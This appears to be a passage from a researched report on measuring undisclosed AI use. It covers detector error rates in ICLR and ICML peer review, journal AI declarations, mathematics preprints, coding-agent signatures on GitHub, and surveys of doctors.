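Accounts of the conference's rules differ too. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (Saha, Juneja and colleagues, 2026) lists ICLR 2026 among the venues that let reviewers use AI only for paraphrasing and grammar. ICLR's own statement, *Policies on Large Language Model Usage at ICLR 2026*, is less strict. It describes AI as helpful for grammar and clarity and requires reviewers to disclose any use. It doesn't ban generating a review from scratch, but warns of two potential ethics violations: falsehoods produced by the model, for which the reviewer is responsible, and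 a breach of confidentiality from giving the model an unpublished paper. The 21% is therefore not a count of rule-breakers, and it includes any reviewers who disclosed their use.

### Correcting the 21%

In Jabarian and Imas's test, Pangram had no false positives at a threshold of 0.5 and detected between 97.3% and 98.7% of AI passages, depending on the model that wrote them. Correcting for those rates raises the 21% only slightly, to between 21.3% and 21.6%. But the test used passages from news, blogs, novels, résumés and customer reviews, and an earlier Pangram model than the one used on ICLR.

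Saha and colleagues tested the commercial version of EditLens on peer reviews. They took human reviews written for conferences between 2013 and 2017, then had AI models polish them, expand their main points or write new reviews of the same papers. The table shows the results for a set of newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| How the review was written | Share that Pangram labeled "AI" |
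|---|---|
| By AI, from the paper and the reviewing guidelines | 97.0% |
| By AI, with general reviewing advice added | 99.3% |
| By AI, expanding a human reviewer's main points | 92.6% |
| By a human, then polished by AI | 3.1% |
| By a human alone | 0% |

The Rogan–Gladen formula assumes two kinds of document, but ICLR's reviews probably include every kind in this table, and different mixtures could produce the same 21% flagged share. Suppose reviewers had AI polish 30% of all reviews, which would add about 0.9 percentage points to the flagged share. If all the other flags came from reviews that AI wrote unaided, those reviews would make up about 20% of the total. If reviewers instead had AI polish none, but gave it the main points to expand for 10% of all reviews, only about 12% would be AI's unaided work.

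Saha and colleagues conclude that the 21% probably overstates the share of fully AI-generated reviews. That seems right if "fully" means that no human judgment went into the review. But the figure is a good estimate of how many reviews consist mainly of AI prose. False positives on purely human writing can explain very little of it, because when Emi ran EditLens on ICLR reviews from 2022, it labeled none of them fully AI-generated.

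Emi also argues that reviewers let AI judge the papers as well as write the reviews, citing the higher scores in reviews with more AI involvement. Abdulhai and colleagues found an average difference of one point. This is some evidence that AI affects scores, but reviewers with few objections to a paper may be more willing to let AI write the review.

A detector that examines the ideas in a review gave very different results from EditLens. Different AI models tend to make similar points about the same paper, while human reviewers make more varied ones. *Sem-Detect* (Duarte, Tufts and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares each review's claims with those in AI-written reviews of the same paper. On reviews of about 600 ICLR 2026 papers, its detector labeled 5% AI-generated, 61% AI-refined and 34% human, while EditLens gave 24%, 32% and 44%.

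Part of this disagreement comes from errors that researchers can correct. In testing, Sem-Detect mislabeled 35% of human reviews as AI-refined, so the 34% it labeled human implies a true share of about half, much closer to the EditLens figure. The gap in AI-generated reviews is harder to explain this way. Sem-Detect found only about 65% of AI-generated reviews when both the models and the prompts were unfamiliar, but even at that rate, the 5% it labeled AI-generated would imply a true share of no more than 8%. Much of the remaining gap may come from reviews in which AI expanded a human's points, since their prose resembles AI writing but their ideas do not.

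Complaints from authors offer another check on the detector. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) found 58 cases in which ICLR authors accused a reviewer of submitting an AI-generated review. Pangram had labeled 50 of those reviews fully AI-generated and two fully human. The agreement is encouraging, but authors mostly notice blatant cases, such as invented citations. Pangram had also published its results online, so some authors may have looked up the label before complaining.

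The true share of AI prose could also be higher than 21%. *IdeaLens* (2026) tested a later version, Pangram 4, on several collections of AI-written peer reviews. Pangram 4 detected 98.5% of one collection but only 75.7% of the reviews that Duarte and colleagues generated. If EditLens had missed the same share of AI-written reviews at ICLR as Pangram 4 missed in the Duarte collection, the corrected figure would be about 28%.

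### What changes the error rates

Detection rates depend on how people use AI. Lee (2026), of the research group Epoch AI, tested three commercial detectors on passages of about 500 words by Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. One detector, Pangram, missed none of the 297 passages that the models wrote from a short prompt, but it missed 10% of those they wrote when given five samples of an author's work to imitate. It missed 25% of the imitations of scientific writing and 1% of the imitations of fiction. It flagged none of the 495 passages written by humans.

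A detector that works well on older models can miss text from newer ones. In a test by Saha and colleagues, the free detector Fast-DetectGPT identified every fully AI-generated review by GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, but only about 70% of those from newer models and more varied prompts. A journal that kept using the old detection rate would underestimate AI use, as it would with outdated reference text.

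Programs called humanizers reword AI text to evade detection. After one humanizer reworded a set of fully AI-generated reviews, the share that Pangram labeled "AI" fell from 100% to 44.6%, though it labeled another 48.2% "mixed." Jabarian and Imas found Pangram largely robust to a different humanizer, but *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) found that detectors caught fewer than 4% of AI-rewritten abstracts after humanizing. Nobody knows how many reviewers use humanizers, but a detection rate measured on unaltered AI text is probably too high for actual reviews.

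Detection rates for lightly edited text also vary widely between studies. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* reports that Pangram flagged 64% of abstracts from 2013 to 2015 after AI had lightly edited them, while Saha and colleagues found that it flagged 3.1% of reviews polished by AI. Differences in the instructions given to the AI model probably explain part of the gap. When Saha and colleagues gave the model the paper under review, or left out the instruction to preserve content, the model often added new points, and Pangram labeled more of the polished reviews "AI."

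Short texts are also harder to classify. In Jabarian and Imas's test, Pangram flagged 2.5% of human-written restaurant reviews under 50 words as AI-generated, but no blog or news passages of that length.

### Writers whose first language is not English

The best-known evidence that detectors can be unfair to non-native English speakers comes from a 2023 study led by Weixin Liang, who also led the work on the mixture estimator. *Who Wrote This?* reports that the team ran seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for the TOEFL, an English proficiency test. On average, the detectors flagged 61.3% of the essays as AI-written, and at least one detector flagged 89 of the 91. After an AI model revised the essays, the average fell to 11.6%, so real AI help made them look more human to the detectors. *Who Wrote This?* cautions that these results may not apply to current detectors.

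*Style as a Confound* (2026) tested 13 detectors on 135,389 academic documents before and after professional editing. Editing lowered the AI scores from some detectors and raised them from others, and the change was large enough to matter in practice for seven of the 13. Wording can therefore change a score even when the author and content stay the same. But a score can change without crossing the threshold for flagging a document, so these results don't show how many more non-native writers a current detector would falsely flag.

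Unequal false-positive rates can also make groups with the same AI use appear to differ. Suppose AI wrote 10% of the reviews by both native and non-native speakers, and the detector catches 90% of these. If it falsely flags 1% of human-written reviews by native speakers and 10% of those by non-native speakers, it will flag 9.9% of all native speakers' reviews and 18% of all non-native speakers' reviews. Correcting both figures with the 1% false-positive rate gives estimates of 10% and 19%. Recovering the true 10% for both groups requires correcting each group's figure with its own false-positive rate.

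### Measuring error rates on local text

A journal can measure its own false-positive rate by running the detector on reviews it received before 2022, when very few people had access to capable language models. Every flag on these reviews is almost certainly a mistake. The journal should use the same detector version and threshold as for the new reviews and calculate separate rates by field, length and language background. If the detector flags none of 3,000 old reviews, the false-positive rate is probably below 0.1%. Unpublished reviews are best, since the detector's developer may have trained it on public ones.

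Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, show that a detector's false-positive rate can vary widely between kinds of documents. They set the threshold of a free version of Pangram's model to give a 1% false-positive rate on standard test texts. On web pages archived from 2019 to 2021, the model flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of bilingual ones. At a detection rate of 72.5%, a researcher who assumed a 1% false-positive rate would report that AI wrote 38% of a set of bilingual pages that contained no AI text.

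The team ran Pangram 4 on 20,100 of the old pages to check whether they contained early AI text. It flagged only two, neither among the 1,593 that the free version had flagged. The free version's flags were therefore almost certainly errors, and one version's error rate can't be used for another. After correcting for both kinds of error, Visokay and colleagues estimate that 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026.

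Recent text can't reliably show how often a detector flags human writing, because some of it may contain AI text. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* found that Pangram flagged none of the original abstracts from 2013 to 2015 but 14.9% of those from 2023 to 2025. Some of the newer flags may be false positives, but many of the flagged abstracts may contain AI text. However, old text can't show how often a detector flags writing by people who have since picked up the habits of AI prose.

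To measure the detection rate, a journal needs AI-written reviews of its own papers. It can have current models write them with a range of prompts, including some that start from a human reviewer's notes. It should exclude texts that the detector's developer used for training. Visokay and colleagues found that including such texts raised the apparent detection rate from 72.5% to 90%, which would have made their prevalence estimate about a fifth too low. The hardest part is choosing the right mix of prompts, since nobody knows how real reviewers use AI. Reporting estimates for several detection rates is safer than choosing one.

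### Why a good estimate is weak evidence against one person

Suppose AI was used in 600 of the 4,000 hypothetical reviews, and the detector has a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate. It will flag 540 AI-assisted reviews and 34 human ones. Correcting for the detector's error rates turns these 574 flags into an estimate that exactly 15% of the reviews were AI-assisted, but it doesn't show which 34 were wrongly flagged. If AI was used in only 45 of the 4,000 reviews, about half of the 80 flagged reviews would be human, so a flag would be much weaker evidence of AI use.

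A detector's false-positive rate is an average, and an individual's rate may be far higher. Someone whose natural style resembles AI prose may be flagged repeatedly, so several flags on one person's work are not independent evidence. Checking more documents also gives someone who didn't use AI more chances to be flagged. With a 1% false-positive rate and independent errors, about 4% of reviewers who wrote four reviews without AI would have at least one flagged. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that false-positive rates rose when it combined each applicant's essays. For single essays, the false-positive rate of the detector GPTZero rose about tenfold when the researchers counted "mixed" labels and accepted less confident results.

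Whether a document counts as AI-generated can also depend on the detector. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reports that GPTZero labeled 108 articles as human out of 500 that Pangram had labeled AI-generated.

At a large conference, even a very low error rate harms many people. Saha and colleagues calculate that across 75,000 reviews, a false-positive rate of 0.1% would mean 75 wrongful accusations, and a rate of 3% would mean 2,250. Patrick Traynor, a computer scientist quoted in the University of Florida's *Commercial AI text detectors lack robustness for high stakes environments* (2026), says that detectors are not reliable enough even to measure the problem. His objection is strongest where many people try to evade detection, because the detection rate is then unknown. Even then, a low false-positive rate, measured locally, supports a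 minimum estimate of AI use.

Conferences differ in how much they rely on detectors. For its 2026 position papers, NeurIPS used Pangram in deciding to reject 178 submissions, 18.4% of the total, and asked for evidence of substantial human work on another 123. Saha and colleagues note that a full paper gives a detector many passages to judge, so a paper that was only polished with AI is unlikely to have most of its text flagged by chance. But this reasoning assumes that errors in different passages are independent, which may not hold when one author wrote them all. In its *ICLR 2026 Response to LLM-Generated Papers and Reviews*, ICLR chose to use detectors only to select papers and reviews for closer checking. It said it would act against a paper only if the senior reviewers handling it found concrete evidence, such as invented references.

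## Estimated use against declared use in papers and reviews

Text analysis and detectors estimate how many authors and reviewers used AI, but not how many disclosed it. To estimate undisclosed use, researchers count the declarations in the same documents and subtract them from the estimate of total use.

### Subtracting the declarations

Let u be the share of documents in which the writer used AI, and c the share in which the writer declared it. If all the declarations are true, the share of documents with undisclosed use is u − c, and the share of AI-assisted documents whose writers didn't declare it is 1 − c/u. Suppose reviewers for the invented journals used AI in 600 of their 4,000 reviews and declared it in 60, so u is 15% and c is 1.5%. Then 13.5% of all reviews, and 90% of the AI-assisted ones, involve undisclosed use. When declarations are this rare, nearly all the error in the result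 comes from the estimate of u.

Subtracting declared use from estimated use works only if both figures describe the same documents. Suppose one of the journals received 1,000 of the 4,000 reviews, and its reviewers used AI in 50 and declared it in 10. A researcher who compares this journal's 1% declaration rate with the 15% rate of AI use across all the journals will conclude that 93% of AI use at this journal was undisclosed, when the true figure is 80%. Both figures must also use the same unit. If AI wrote 5% of all the text, subtracting the 1.5% of reviews with a declaration gives 3.5%, which is neither a share of the text nor a share of the reviews.

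Many journals also exempt light editing from their disclosure rules. *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing* (Matsubara, 2026) reports that journals typically ask for a declaration when authors use AI to create, revise or edit text, but not when they use it to check grammar and spelling. Suppose AI only corrected the grammar in 250 of the 600 reviews, and 10 of the 60 declarations came from those. Of the 540 reviews with undisclosed use, 240 needed no declaration and 300 broke the rule. Correcting grammar barely changes word frequencies, so a text analysis might find only the other 350 reviews. Subtracting all 60 declarations from 350 would leave 290, which is close to the 300 violations but only about half of the 540 reviews with undisclosed use.

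### One declaration for every 40 papers

He and Bu made this comparison in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (2025), which PNAS published in 2026. They collected 5,235,012 papers dated January 2021 to June 2025 from 5,114 journals that rank in the top quarter of their fields. In January 2025, 3,556 of these journals required authors to declare AI use, 27 banned it, two allowed it without a declaration, and 1,529 had no policy that He and Bu could find. By October, nearly 800 more required a declaration.

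He and Bu estimated use by applying the mixture estimator to the adjectives in the abstracts, and checked the trend with marker words, excess words and a detector. To count declarations, they obtained the full text of 164,579 papers. They searched these for the names of AI tools and for phrases about using AI, then used a language model to classify each passage as declaring help with writing or describing AI as part of the research. Of the 75,172 papers published since 2023, 76 (0.1%) declared AI help with writing.

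In early 2023, only 0.01% of papers declared AI help with writing. Two years later, in the first quarter of 2025, 0.43% did. For that quarter, He and Bu report about one declaration for every 40 papers with statistical signs of AI use, which puts the estimated AI share at roughly 17%.

The gap between estimated and declared use is certainly large, but the ratio of 40 is much less certain. The full-text sample includes only 4,513 papers from 2025, so the 0.43% represents at most 19 papers, and chance alone would allow a ratio from about 25 to 70. The mixture estimator also measures the share of text, not of papers, and many authors use AI for only part of a paper. Holzwarth and colleagues counted documents and found signs of AI in 31% of biomedical abstracts from 2024, which would make the ratio about 70.

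The full-text papers that He and Bu searched for declarations also came disproportionately from open-access journals. Two thirds were from journals in which more than three quarters of articles are open access, compared with 27% of the papers they started from. AI use grew faster in open-access journals, so these papers probably contained more AI text than average.

Missed declarations would lower the ratio. Some journals collect declarations through the submission system or a cover letter, which readers never see, and a keyword search can miss unusual wording. *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* found declarations in 51 of 2,046 articles, or 2.5%. HKUST Library describes a manual check of 200 random papers, 1% of which had a declaration. These counts cover other fields and periods, but they make it plausible that He and Bu missed some declarations.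 Even if the true declaration rate in early 2025 was five times what they found, only about one in eight papers with signs of AI use would have declared it.

AI use grew about equally fast in journals with and without an AI policy. He and Bu conclude that the policies have failed to restrain it, but most of the policies weren't meant to. Nearly all of them allow AI for writing and editing, and a rule that permits AI and asks for a declaration should increase declarations rather than reduce use. There is little sign that the policies increased declarations, since journals with a policy made up about 70% of all the journals and published about two thirds of the 76 declarations. This is weak evidence, though, because there were few declarations and He and Bu didn't know when each journal adopted its policy, so some of the papers may be older than the policy.

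### Caution or lying

He and Bu suggest several reasons why authors don't disclose AI use. Authors may not know the rules or how much AI use requires a declaration. They may also worry that editors and reviewers will doubt their originality and judge them more harshly. He and Bu say these worries, along with unsettled norms, lead authors to take a "cautious approach" to disclosure.

Alex Glynn, a data scientist at the University of Louisville, rejects that description. He told Bradford, in *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use*, that he would call failure to disclose "a lie," and compared it to hiding a conflict of interest. Glynn agrees with He and Bu that true use is probably higher than they estimated. But he partly blames publishers, who exempt "light editing" without saying where it ends, and he wants them to drop the exemption.

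Accusing these authors of lying is fairer in some cases than in others. An author who had AI rewrite her discussion section and ignored a clear instruction to disclose it has misled her readers, but one who only had it correct her use of articles and prepositions may have reasonably concluded that the same instruction didn't apply. He and Bu acknowledge that their method can't distinguish polishing text from generating it, so their data can't show how many authors did each.

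Some authors know that they are not disclosing all their AI use. *Why Authors Aren't Disclosing AI Use* (The Scholarly Kitchen, 2026) draws on its writer's experience training more than 30,000 researchers across Europe in responsible AI use, and reports that they often confess to using AI far more than they like to admit. Matsubara adds that journals rarely explain how they treat a declaration. Authors may suspect that a well-written manuscript will score lower if they credit AI for the prose.

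### Asking authors when they submit

An author who leaves an AI-use statement out of a paper may have forgotten it, but that is less likely when the journal requires an answer. The American Association for Cancer Research requires authors to disclose AI use when they submit a manuscript, and it ran a detector on the submissions. In *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, Evanko and Di Natale report the results for ten of its journals from 2021 to 2024. The detector flagged 0.2% of abstracts submitted before ChatGPT's release. In 2024, it flagged 23% of abstracts and 10% of methods sections.

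Price (2025), in *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews*, quotes a report in *Nature* that less than 25% of the association's authors disclosed their AI use. This more likely refers to authors whose text the detector flagged than to all authors. In that case, if the rate held in 2024, at least 2,060 of the year's 11,959 abstracts, or 17%, contained AI text that the authors had not declared. This count includes editing, translation and text that AI wrote from scratch, because the detector couldn't separate them. If the 25% instead refers to all authors, declarations could have matched the 23% of abstracts that were flagged, and there might be no gap.

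In April 2024, the medical publisher BMJ Group began requiring authors to disclose AI use. AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues, in *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*, examined the next 25,114 submissions to 49 of its journals and found that 5.7% declared AI use. They contrast this with surveys in which 50% to 76% of researchers said they used AI in their research. That comparison exaggerates the gap because the surveys count people, who may use AI on only some of their papers. The cancer journals' 23% is a fairer benchmark, since it also counts biomedical submissions from 2024. If the same share of BMJ submissions used AI, about a quarter of those would have declared it, although the two publishers' authors may differ.

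Both results suggest that authors declare AI use more often when a journal makes them answer than when it leaves them to add a statement, but that most still don't declare it. The *Journal of Clinical Investigation* and its sister journal *JCI Insight* now go further and require an AI statement in every published paper, so an author who wants to hide AI use there has to write something false. In *AI policies for authors, reviewers, and editors at the JCI*, Jackson, Williams and colleagues (2026) promise no penalty for using AI.

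### Reviewers who had agreed not to use AI

Reviewers have strong reason not to declare AI use when a journal bans it, so nearly all estimated use at such journals is undisclosed. The cancer journals banned AI in peer review in late 2023. The number of flagged reviews then fell from 46 to 34 in a quarter, a 26% drop that could be due to chance. Evanko and Di Natale describe it as a drop of more than 50%. The number soon rose again, and in 2024 the detector flagged 348 of 7,211 reviews, or 4.8%. At the false-positive rate measured on older reviews, about two of the 348 would be mistakes.

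Some of those reviewers may not have known about the ban. The organizers of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) ruled out that explanation by getting reviewers' agreement in advance. They had two policies, one that banned AI and one that let reviewers use it to understand papers and polish their reviews. They applied the ban only to people who had chosen it or said that either policy was fine. These reviewers may not all have opposed AI, because ICML's *Intro LLM Policy* required anyone whose own paper would be reviewed without AI to be willing to review without it too.

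*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use AI used it anyway, in 795 reviews, or about 1% of all reviews at the conference. Fifty-one of them used it in more than half of their reviews. A person checked every case. The conference rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, because the reviewers responsible for them had broken the agreement.

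The true number of violations must be higher, because the check mostly caught reviewers who gave a paper to a chatbot and pasted its answer into the form. It would usually have missed a reviewer who rewrote the answer or only asked the chatbot what was wrong with the paper. The check was also easy to evade, its existence was public for almost the whole review period, and it didn't always work even in the organizers' own tests. The 1% is a share of all reviews, including those by people who were allowed to use AI. If the ban covered half the reviews, the rate among those would be 2%.

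ICML's figure is therefore a poor estimate of how many reviewers use AI, but unusually strong evidence that some hide it. Vague rules about light editing cannot explain these 795 reviews, because the reviewers had agreed to use no AI at all.

### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematicians have recently become much more open about using AI. The share of math preprints that acknowledged AI use rose from 4% in April to 25% in August (Abrishami 2026, *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*). For *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, De Bie (2026) read all 152 new preprints in two fields during one week in September. In 53 of them the authors said they had used AI for the mathematics, and in another eight for language, typesetting or figures, so 40% declared some use.

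These counts don't show what share of mathematicians' AI use is now declared. Only six of De Bie's 152 papers stated that no AI was used, and 85 said nothing. If none of the 85 involved AI, all AI use was declared. If all 85 did, 96% of the papers involved AI and well over half of those didn't declare it. De Bie thinks the declarations probably understate mathematical use.

Part of the rise must come from greater use. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) write in *Mathematics of the Future* that AI models became able to do mathematical research in 2026 and can now produce a decent result within an hour. But if the same fraction of users declared AI in April as in August, use must have grown sixfold in four months, from at most 16% in April. That is possible for AI that helps to prove theorems but hard to believe for AI use of every kind, so mathematicians probably also became more willing to declare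 it.

The kind of help may explain why. An author gains nothing by admitting that a chatbot improved her English, and may lose some respect. But if she presents a chatbot's proof as her own, she is claiming credit for a discovery, and colleagues might find out by putting the same question to the same model. Mathematicians have also pressed each other to be open. Monash Lens' *Generative AI has changed mathematics forever. Where to from here?* reports that thousands of them have signed the Leiden Declaration, which calls for full disclosure. De Bie wrote to all 152 papers' authors asking for a statement, and several promised to add one. Credit for proofs can't be the whole explanation, since Abrishami's *LLM use is acknowledged almost as often as specialized AI tools* finds that 17% of biology preprints also acknowledge using language models.

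Formal rules seem to have mattered less. De Bie counted disclosure statements before the publisher Springer's plan to make them compulsory took effect. SODA, a leading algorithms conference, already required disclosure for its 2027 meeting, but Kretschmer, who helped select its papers, calls the rule so vague as to be "effectively useless" in *On AI Disclosures* (2026). Authors who broke it were rarely punished, and few who complied gave enough detail to be helpful. At least 12 of the 42 papers assigned to him were poor work that relied heavily on AI. In its reply to reviewers, one team admitted that AI had written its entire submission and that no one on the team had read it. The team had wanted to see whether the paper would get past human reviewers who did not know this.

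## Estimating hidden use by engineers and clinicians

Papers and reviews are long, mostly original and fairly easy for researchers to obtain, but little of what engineers and doctors write is. Companies keep design calculations and source code confidential, and privacy law protects patient records. A reply to a patient may be two sentences long, a discharge letter follows a template, and much engineering work consists of code, drawings and numbers. AI use may also leave no trace in the record, as when a doctor asks a chatbot which of two diagnoses is more likely and writes up the answer in her own words.

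Software is the easiest of these fields to study, because many programmers publish their code.

### Commits that name an AI tool

Programmers save their work in commits, which are batches of changes with a short message and the authors' names. On GitHub, the main site for sharing code, anyone can read the commits of public projects. Coding agents, AI systems that carry out whole programming tasks, often add their names to the commits they help write. In early 2026 METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI systems, cited an estimate that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, authored about 4% of GitHub commits. O'Laughlin, Eliahou Ontiveros and Nanos (2026), in *Claude Code is the Inflection Point*, gave the same figure for public commits and expected it to pass 20% by the end of the year.

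An agent's signature on a commit discloses AI use, much like an AI statement in a paper, so counting signatures measures disclosed use. Programmers can turn the signature off in the agent's settings, and code they paste from a chatbot or accept from an autocomplete tool usually has no signature. The 4% therefore leaves out undisclosed use and every agent other than Claude Code.

On December 1, 2026, Amplifying (2026), a company that tracks coding agents, checked the 1,990 newest public pull requests (proposals to add changes to a project) for any agent's signature and found one on 17.8% of them. This figure counts pull requests instead of commits and includes all agents, so its closeness to the forecast of 20% doesn't show that the forecast was accurate. Amplifying's *Coding Agents Index* describes every count as a minimum and warns that some large counts can vary by 30% to 40% between runs.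 Claude Code accounts for 83% of the signed work in the index, but this share may be high partly because Claude Code signs its work more consistently than other agents do.

In *Agentic Much?*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) also searched 128,018 GitHub projects for other traces of coding agents. Agents read instructions from files with names such as CLAUDE.md, which many teams store with their code. Other teams keep these files off the site, but their list of excluded files is often public and shows that the files exist. The researchers estimated that 22% to 29% of projects had adopted agents by February 2026. Their companion paper, *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), estimated the share at 15% to 19% in October 2025.

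The upper figures include an allowance for hidden use. The clearest example of the calculation is in the team's later study of 12,794 newer projects, *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026). Of these projects, 7,680 had agent files or listed them as files to leave out, which suggests they had set up an agent. Only 73% of the 7,680 also had signed work, meaning a commit or pull request with an agent's name on it. Among the other 5,114 projects, 1,510 had signed work. If signatures reveal only 73% of the projects using agents there too, the true number is 1,510 divided by 0.73, or about 2,060. Adding the 7,680 gives 76% of all the projects, compared with 72% that had a visible trace.

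Ecologists use the same calculation, called capture–recapture, to estimate the size of an animal population from two incomplete counts. The calculation assumes that the two kinds of trace are independent, but a team that wants to hide its AI use will probably remove both. If another 1,000 of the projects had removed both, the true share would be 84%, but the estimate would still be 76%.

These projects are also unusual because all of them had attracted some attention on GitHub and many build tools for AI agents. Among older projects, the same method detected agent use in 26% to 33% in April 2026. A project counts if it has a single trace of an agent, whether the agent wrote one commit or nearly all of them. Of the new projects with agent files, 41% had an agent's name on more than a fifth of their commits, and 23% had no commits with an agent's name.

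### Classifiers for AI-written code

A classifier can detect AI-written code even when programmers don't disclose that they used AI. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained one on Python functions, small blocks of code that each do one job. They collected about 4,000 functions written by human programmers, including a sample from 2018, before capable coding models existed. For each function, one language model described in English what it did, and another wrote a new function from the description. Because the human and AI functions did the same jobs, the classifier had to learn differences in style. The team then ran it on public GitHub code and corrected for its errors with the formula that researchers use for text detectors.

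In the published version of their study, Daniotti and colleagues analyzed more than 30 million commits by 160,097 developers and estimated that AI writes 29% of Python functions in the United States. Their preprint, which used data up to December 2024, estimated 30% for the United States, 24% for Germany and 12% for China. Coding agents came into wide use only in 2025, so very little of this code can have carried an agent's signature. Colleagues may still have known that AI wrote it, but the result suggests that counting signatures can miss a lot of AI-written code.

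The classifier's AI examples came from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini, and newer models may write code that looks different, just as they use different marker words in prose. The team considered only functions in which a commit changed more than 80% of the lines, which leaves out small repairs by AI. A function that a person began and AI finished may not resemble either the human or the AI examples. The study also covers only open-source Python, and its figure for China may be inaccurate because many Chinese programmers use another site.

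The preprint also estimated that AI wrote 41% of the code from people who had just joined GitHub and 28% of the code from the most experienced users. Some of this gap could come from false positives, if beginners write simple, textbook-like code that resembles a model's. Suppose the classifier catches 90% of AI-written functions and falsely flags 5% of human-written functions on average, but 15% of those written by beginners. Beginners who used AI for 28% of their functions would then appear to use it for 36%.

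### Company logs

Employers can see code that never reaches GitHub. Logs from an autocomplete tool record which suggestions programmers accepted, so employers don't have to rely on programmers' honesty or on the style of the code. An older study cited by Robbes and colleagues found that 8% of the code at Meta came from such a tool.

These logs cover only the tools the company supplies, so they leave out private use, which the employer knows least about. They also count code that programmers accepted, even if programmers later rewrote or deleted it. Suppose a team produces 10,000 lines of finished code. It accepted 1,000 lines from the approved tool but rewrote half of them by hand, and it pasted another 1,000 from a private chatbot. The AI share would be 10% based on the log, but AI actually wrote 15% of the finished code.

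### Engineering outside software

We can learn very little from these estimates about hidden AI use in aviation, nuclear, civil or medical-device engineering. Firms in these fields keep most of their code and calculations private, and a bridge's load calculation has little in common with an open-source Python function, so applying Daniotti and colleagues' 29% to flight software or reactor safety analysis would be a guess. Even for ordinary software, they had to assume that companies' closed projects use AI as much as open ones when they estimated AI's economic value.

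Surveys are a more realistic option, but they would have to measure how often the designer and checker of the same work both use AI, as well as how many engineers use it. In much safety-critical engineering, a second person checks the first person's work, and the check is less likely to catch errors if both relied on the same model. Suppose 30% of designers and 30% of checkers use AI without saying so. Those rates alone don't determine how often both use it on the same design. The figure is 9% if they use it independently, could be as high as 30% if AI use is concentrated in certain offices, and is zero if no AI user ever checks another's work.

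To find the share of designs in which both the designer and the checker used AI, a survey would have to ask both of them about the same piece of work and link their anonymous answers. With a crosswise question and 1,000 such pairs, the standard error on the 9% figure would be 3.3 percentage points. A single firm would rarely have that many pairs, so a regulator or professional body would probably have to run the survey.

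### What doctors report

One research team surveys about 1,000 British general practitioners (family doctors) every year. The share who said they had used generative AI in clinical practice was 20% in February 2024, 25% in January 2025 and 52% in January 2026. The 2025 figure comes from *General practitioners’ adoption of generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Blease, Hagström and colleagues, 2025), and the 2026 figure from *Generative artificial intelligence adoption and the future of the primary care profession* (Blease, Garcia Sanchez and colleagues, 2026). The table shows what the doctors used and two of their purposes for using it, as shares of all respondents.

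| | January 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any generative AI in clinical practice | 25% | 52% |
| ChatGPT | 18% | 35% |
| Heidi Health, which drafts notes from consultations | 4% | 24% |
| AI for suggesting possible diagnoses | 7% | 14% |
| AI for treatment options | 6% | 14% |

The rise of 27 points (24 in the 2026 paper) is far too large to be chance, since its standard error is about 2 points. Doctors may have become more willing to admit their use, but that can't explain most of the rise. If the true figure had already been 52% in 2025, more than half of users would have had to deny their use, at a time when only 3% of doctors said their employer had banned such tools.

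The level of AI use is less certain than the trend. The researchers recruited through a website for doctors. About 9,400 general practitioners logged in while the 2026 survey was running, and 1,116 opened it. Doctors who respond to an online survey may be keener on AI than those who don't. On the other hand, the researchers asked about tools that doctors used "purposefully," so the results leave out AI that doctors used without realizing it.

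Doctors whose employers had banned AI reported more use in 2025 than those without a ban. Blease and colleagues call this worrying, but only 35 doctors reported a ban. Employers may have banned AI because their staff were already using it, and doctors who use AI are more likely to have learned their employer's rule.

The published results do not show how much of this use was undisclosed. Partners made up 44% of the 2026 sample, and because they own their practices, the idea of hiding AI use from an employer hardly applies to them. Their patients, and the hospital doctors who read their referral letters, may still not know that they use AI. The survey could measure disclosure by asking AI users whom they had told.

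American surveys give higher figures. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), more than 80% of 1,692 doctors said they used AI professionally, twice the share in 2023. The fieldwork began in the same month as the British survey's, but the question was broader. It covered any use of AI in a professional context, including research summaries and software that the hospital itself installed.

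Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* describes an analysis of 270 million queries that 950,000 American doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants sent to OpenEvidence, an AI service that answers medical questions. The number of monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. About 52% of the queries concerned clinical decisions, often outside the clinician's specialty. The query logs contain the questions behind a decision, which a patient's notes do not. But they cover only one service and don't show whether the clinician's employer, colleagues or patients knew about the use.

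### Approved scribes and private chatbots

An AI scribe is software that listens to a consultation and drafts the notes. When a hospital buys one, it knows who has an account and can often compare the draft with the final version. HealthDay's *AI scribe use modestly reduces clinical documentation time* (2026) reports that 21% of 8,581 clinicians at five American academic institutions had adopted scribes. Their employers know about this use, but it may not be disclosed to a patient or to the next doctor.

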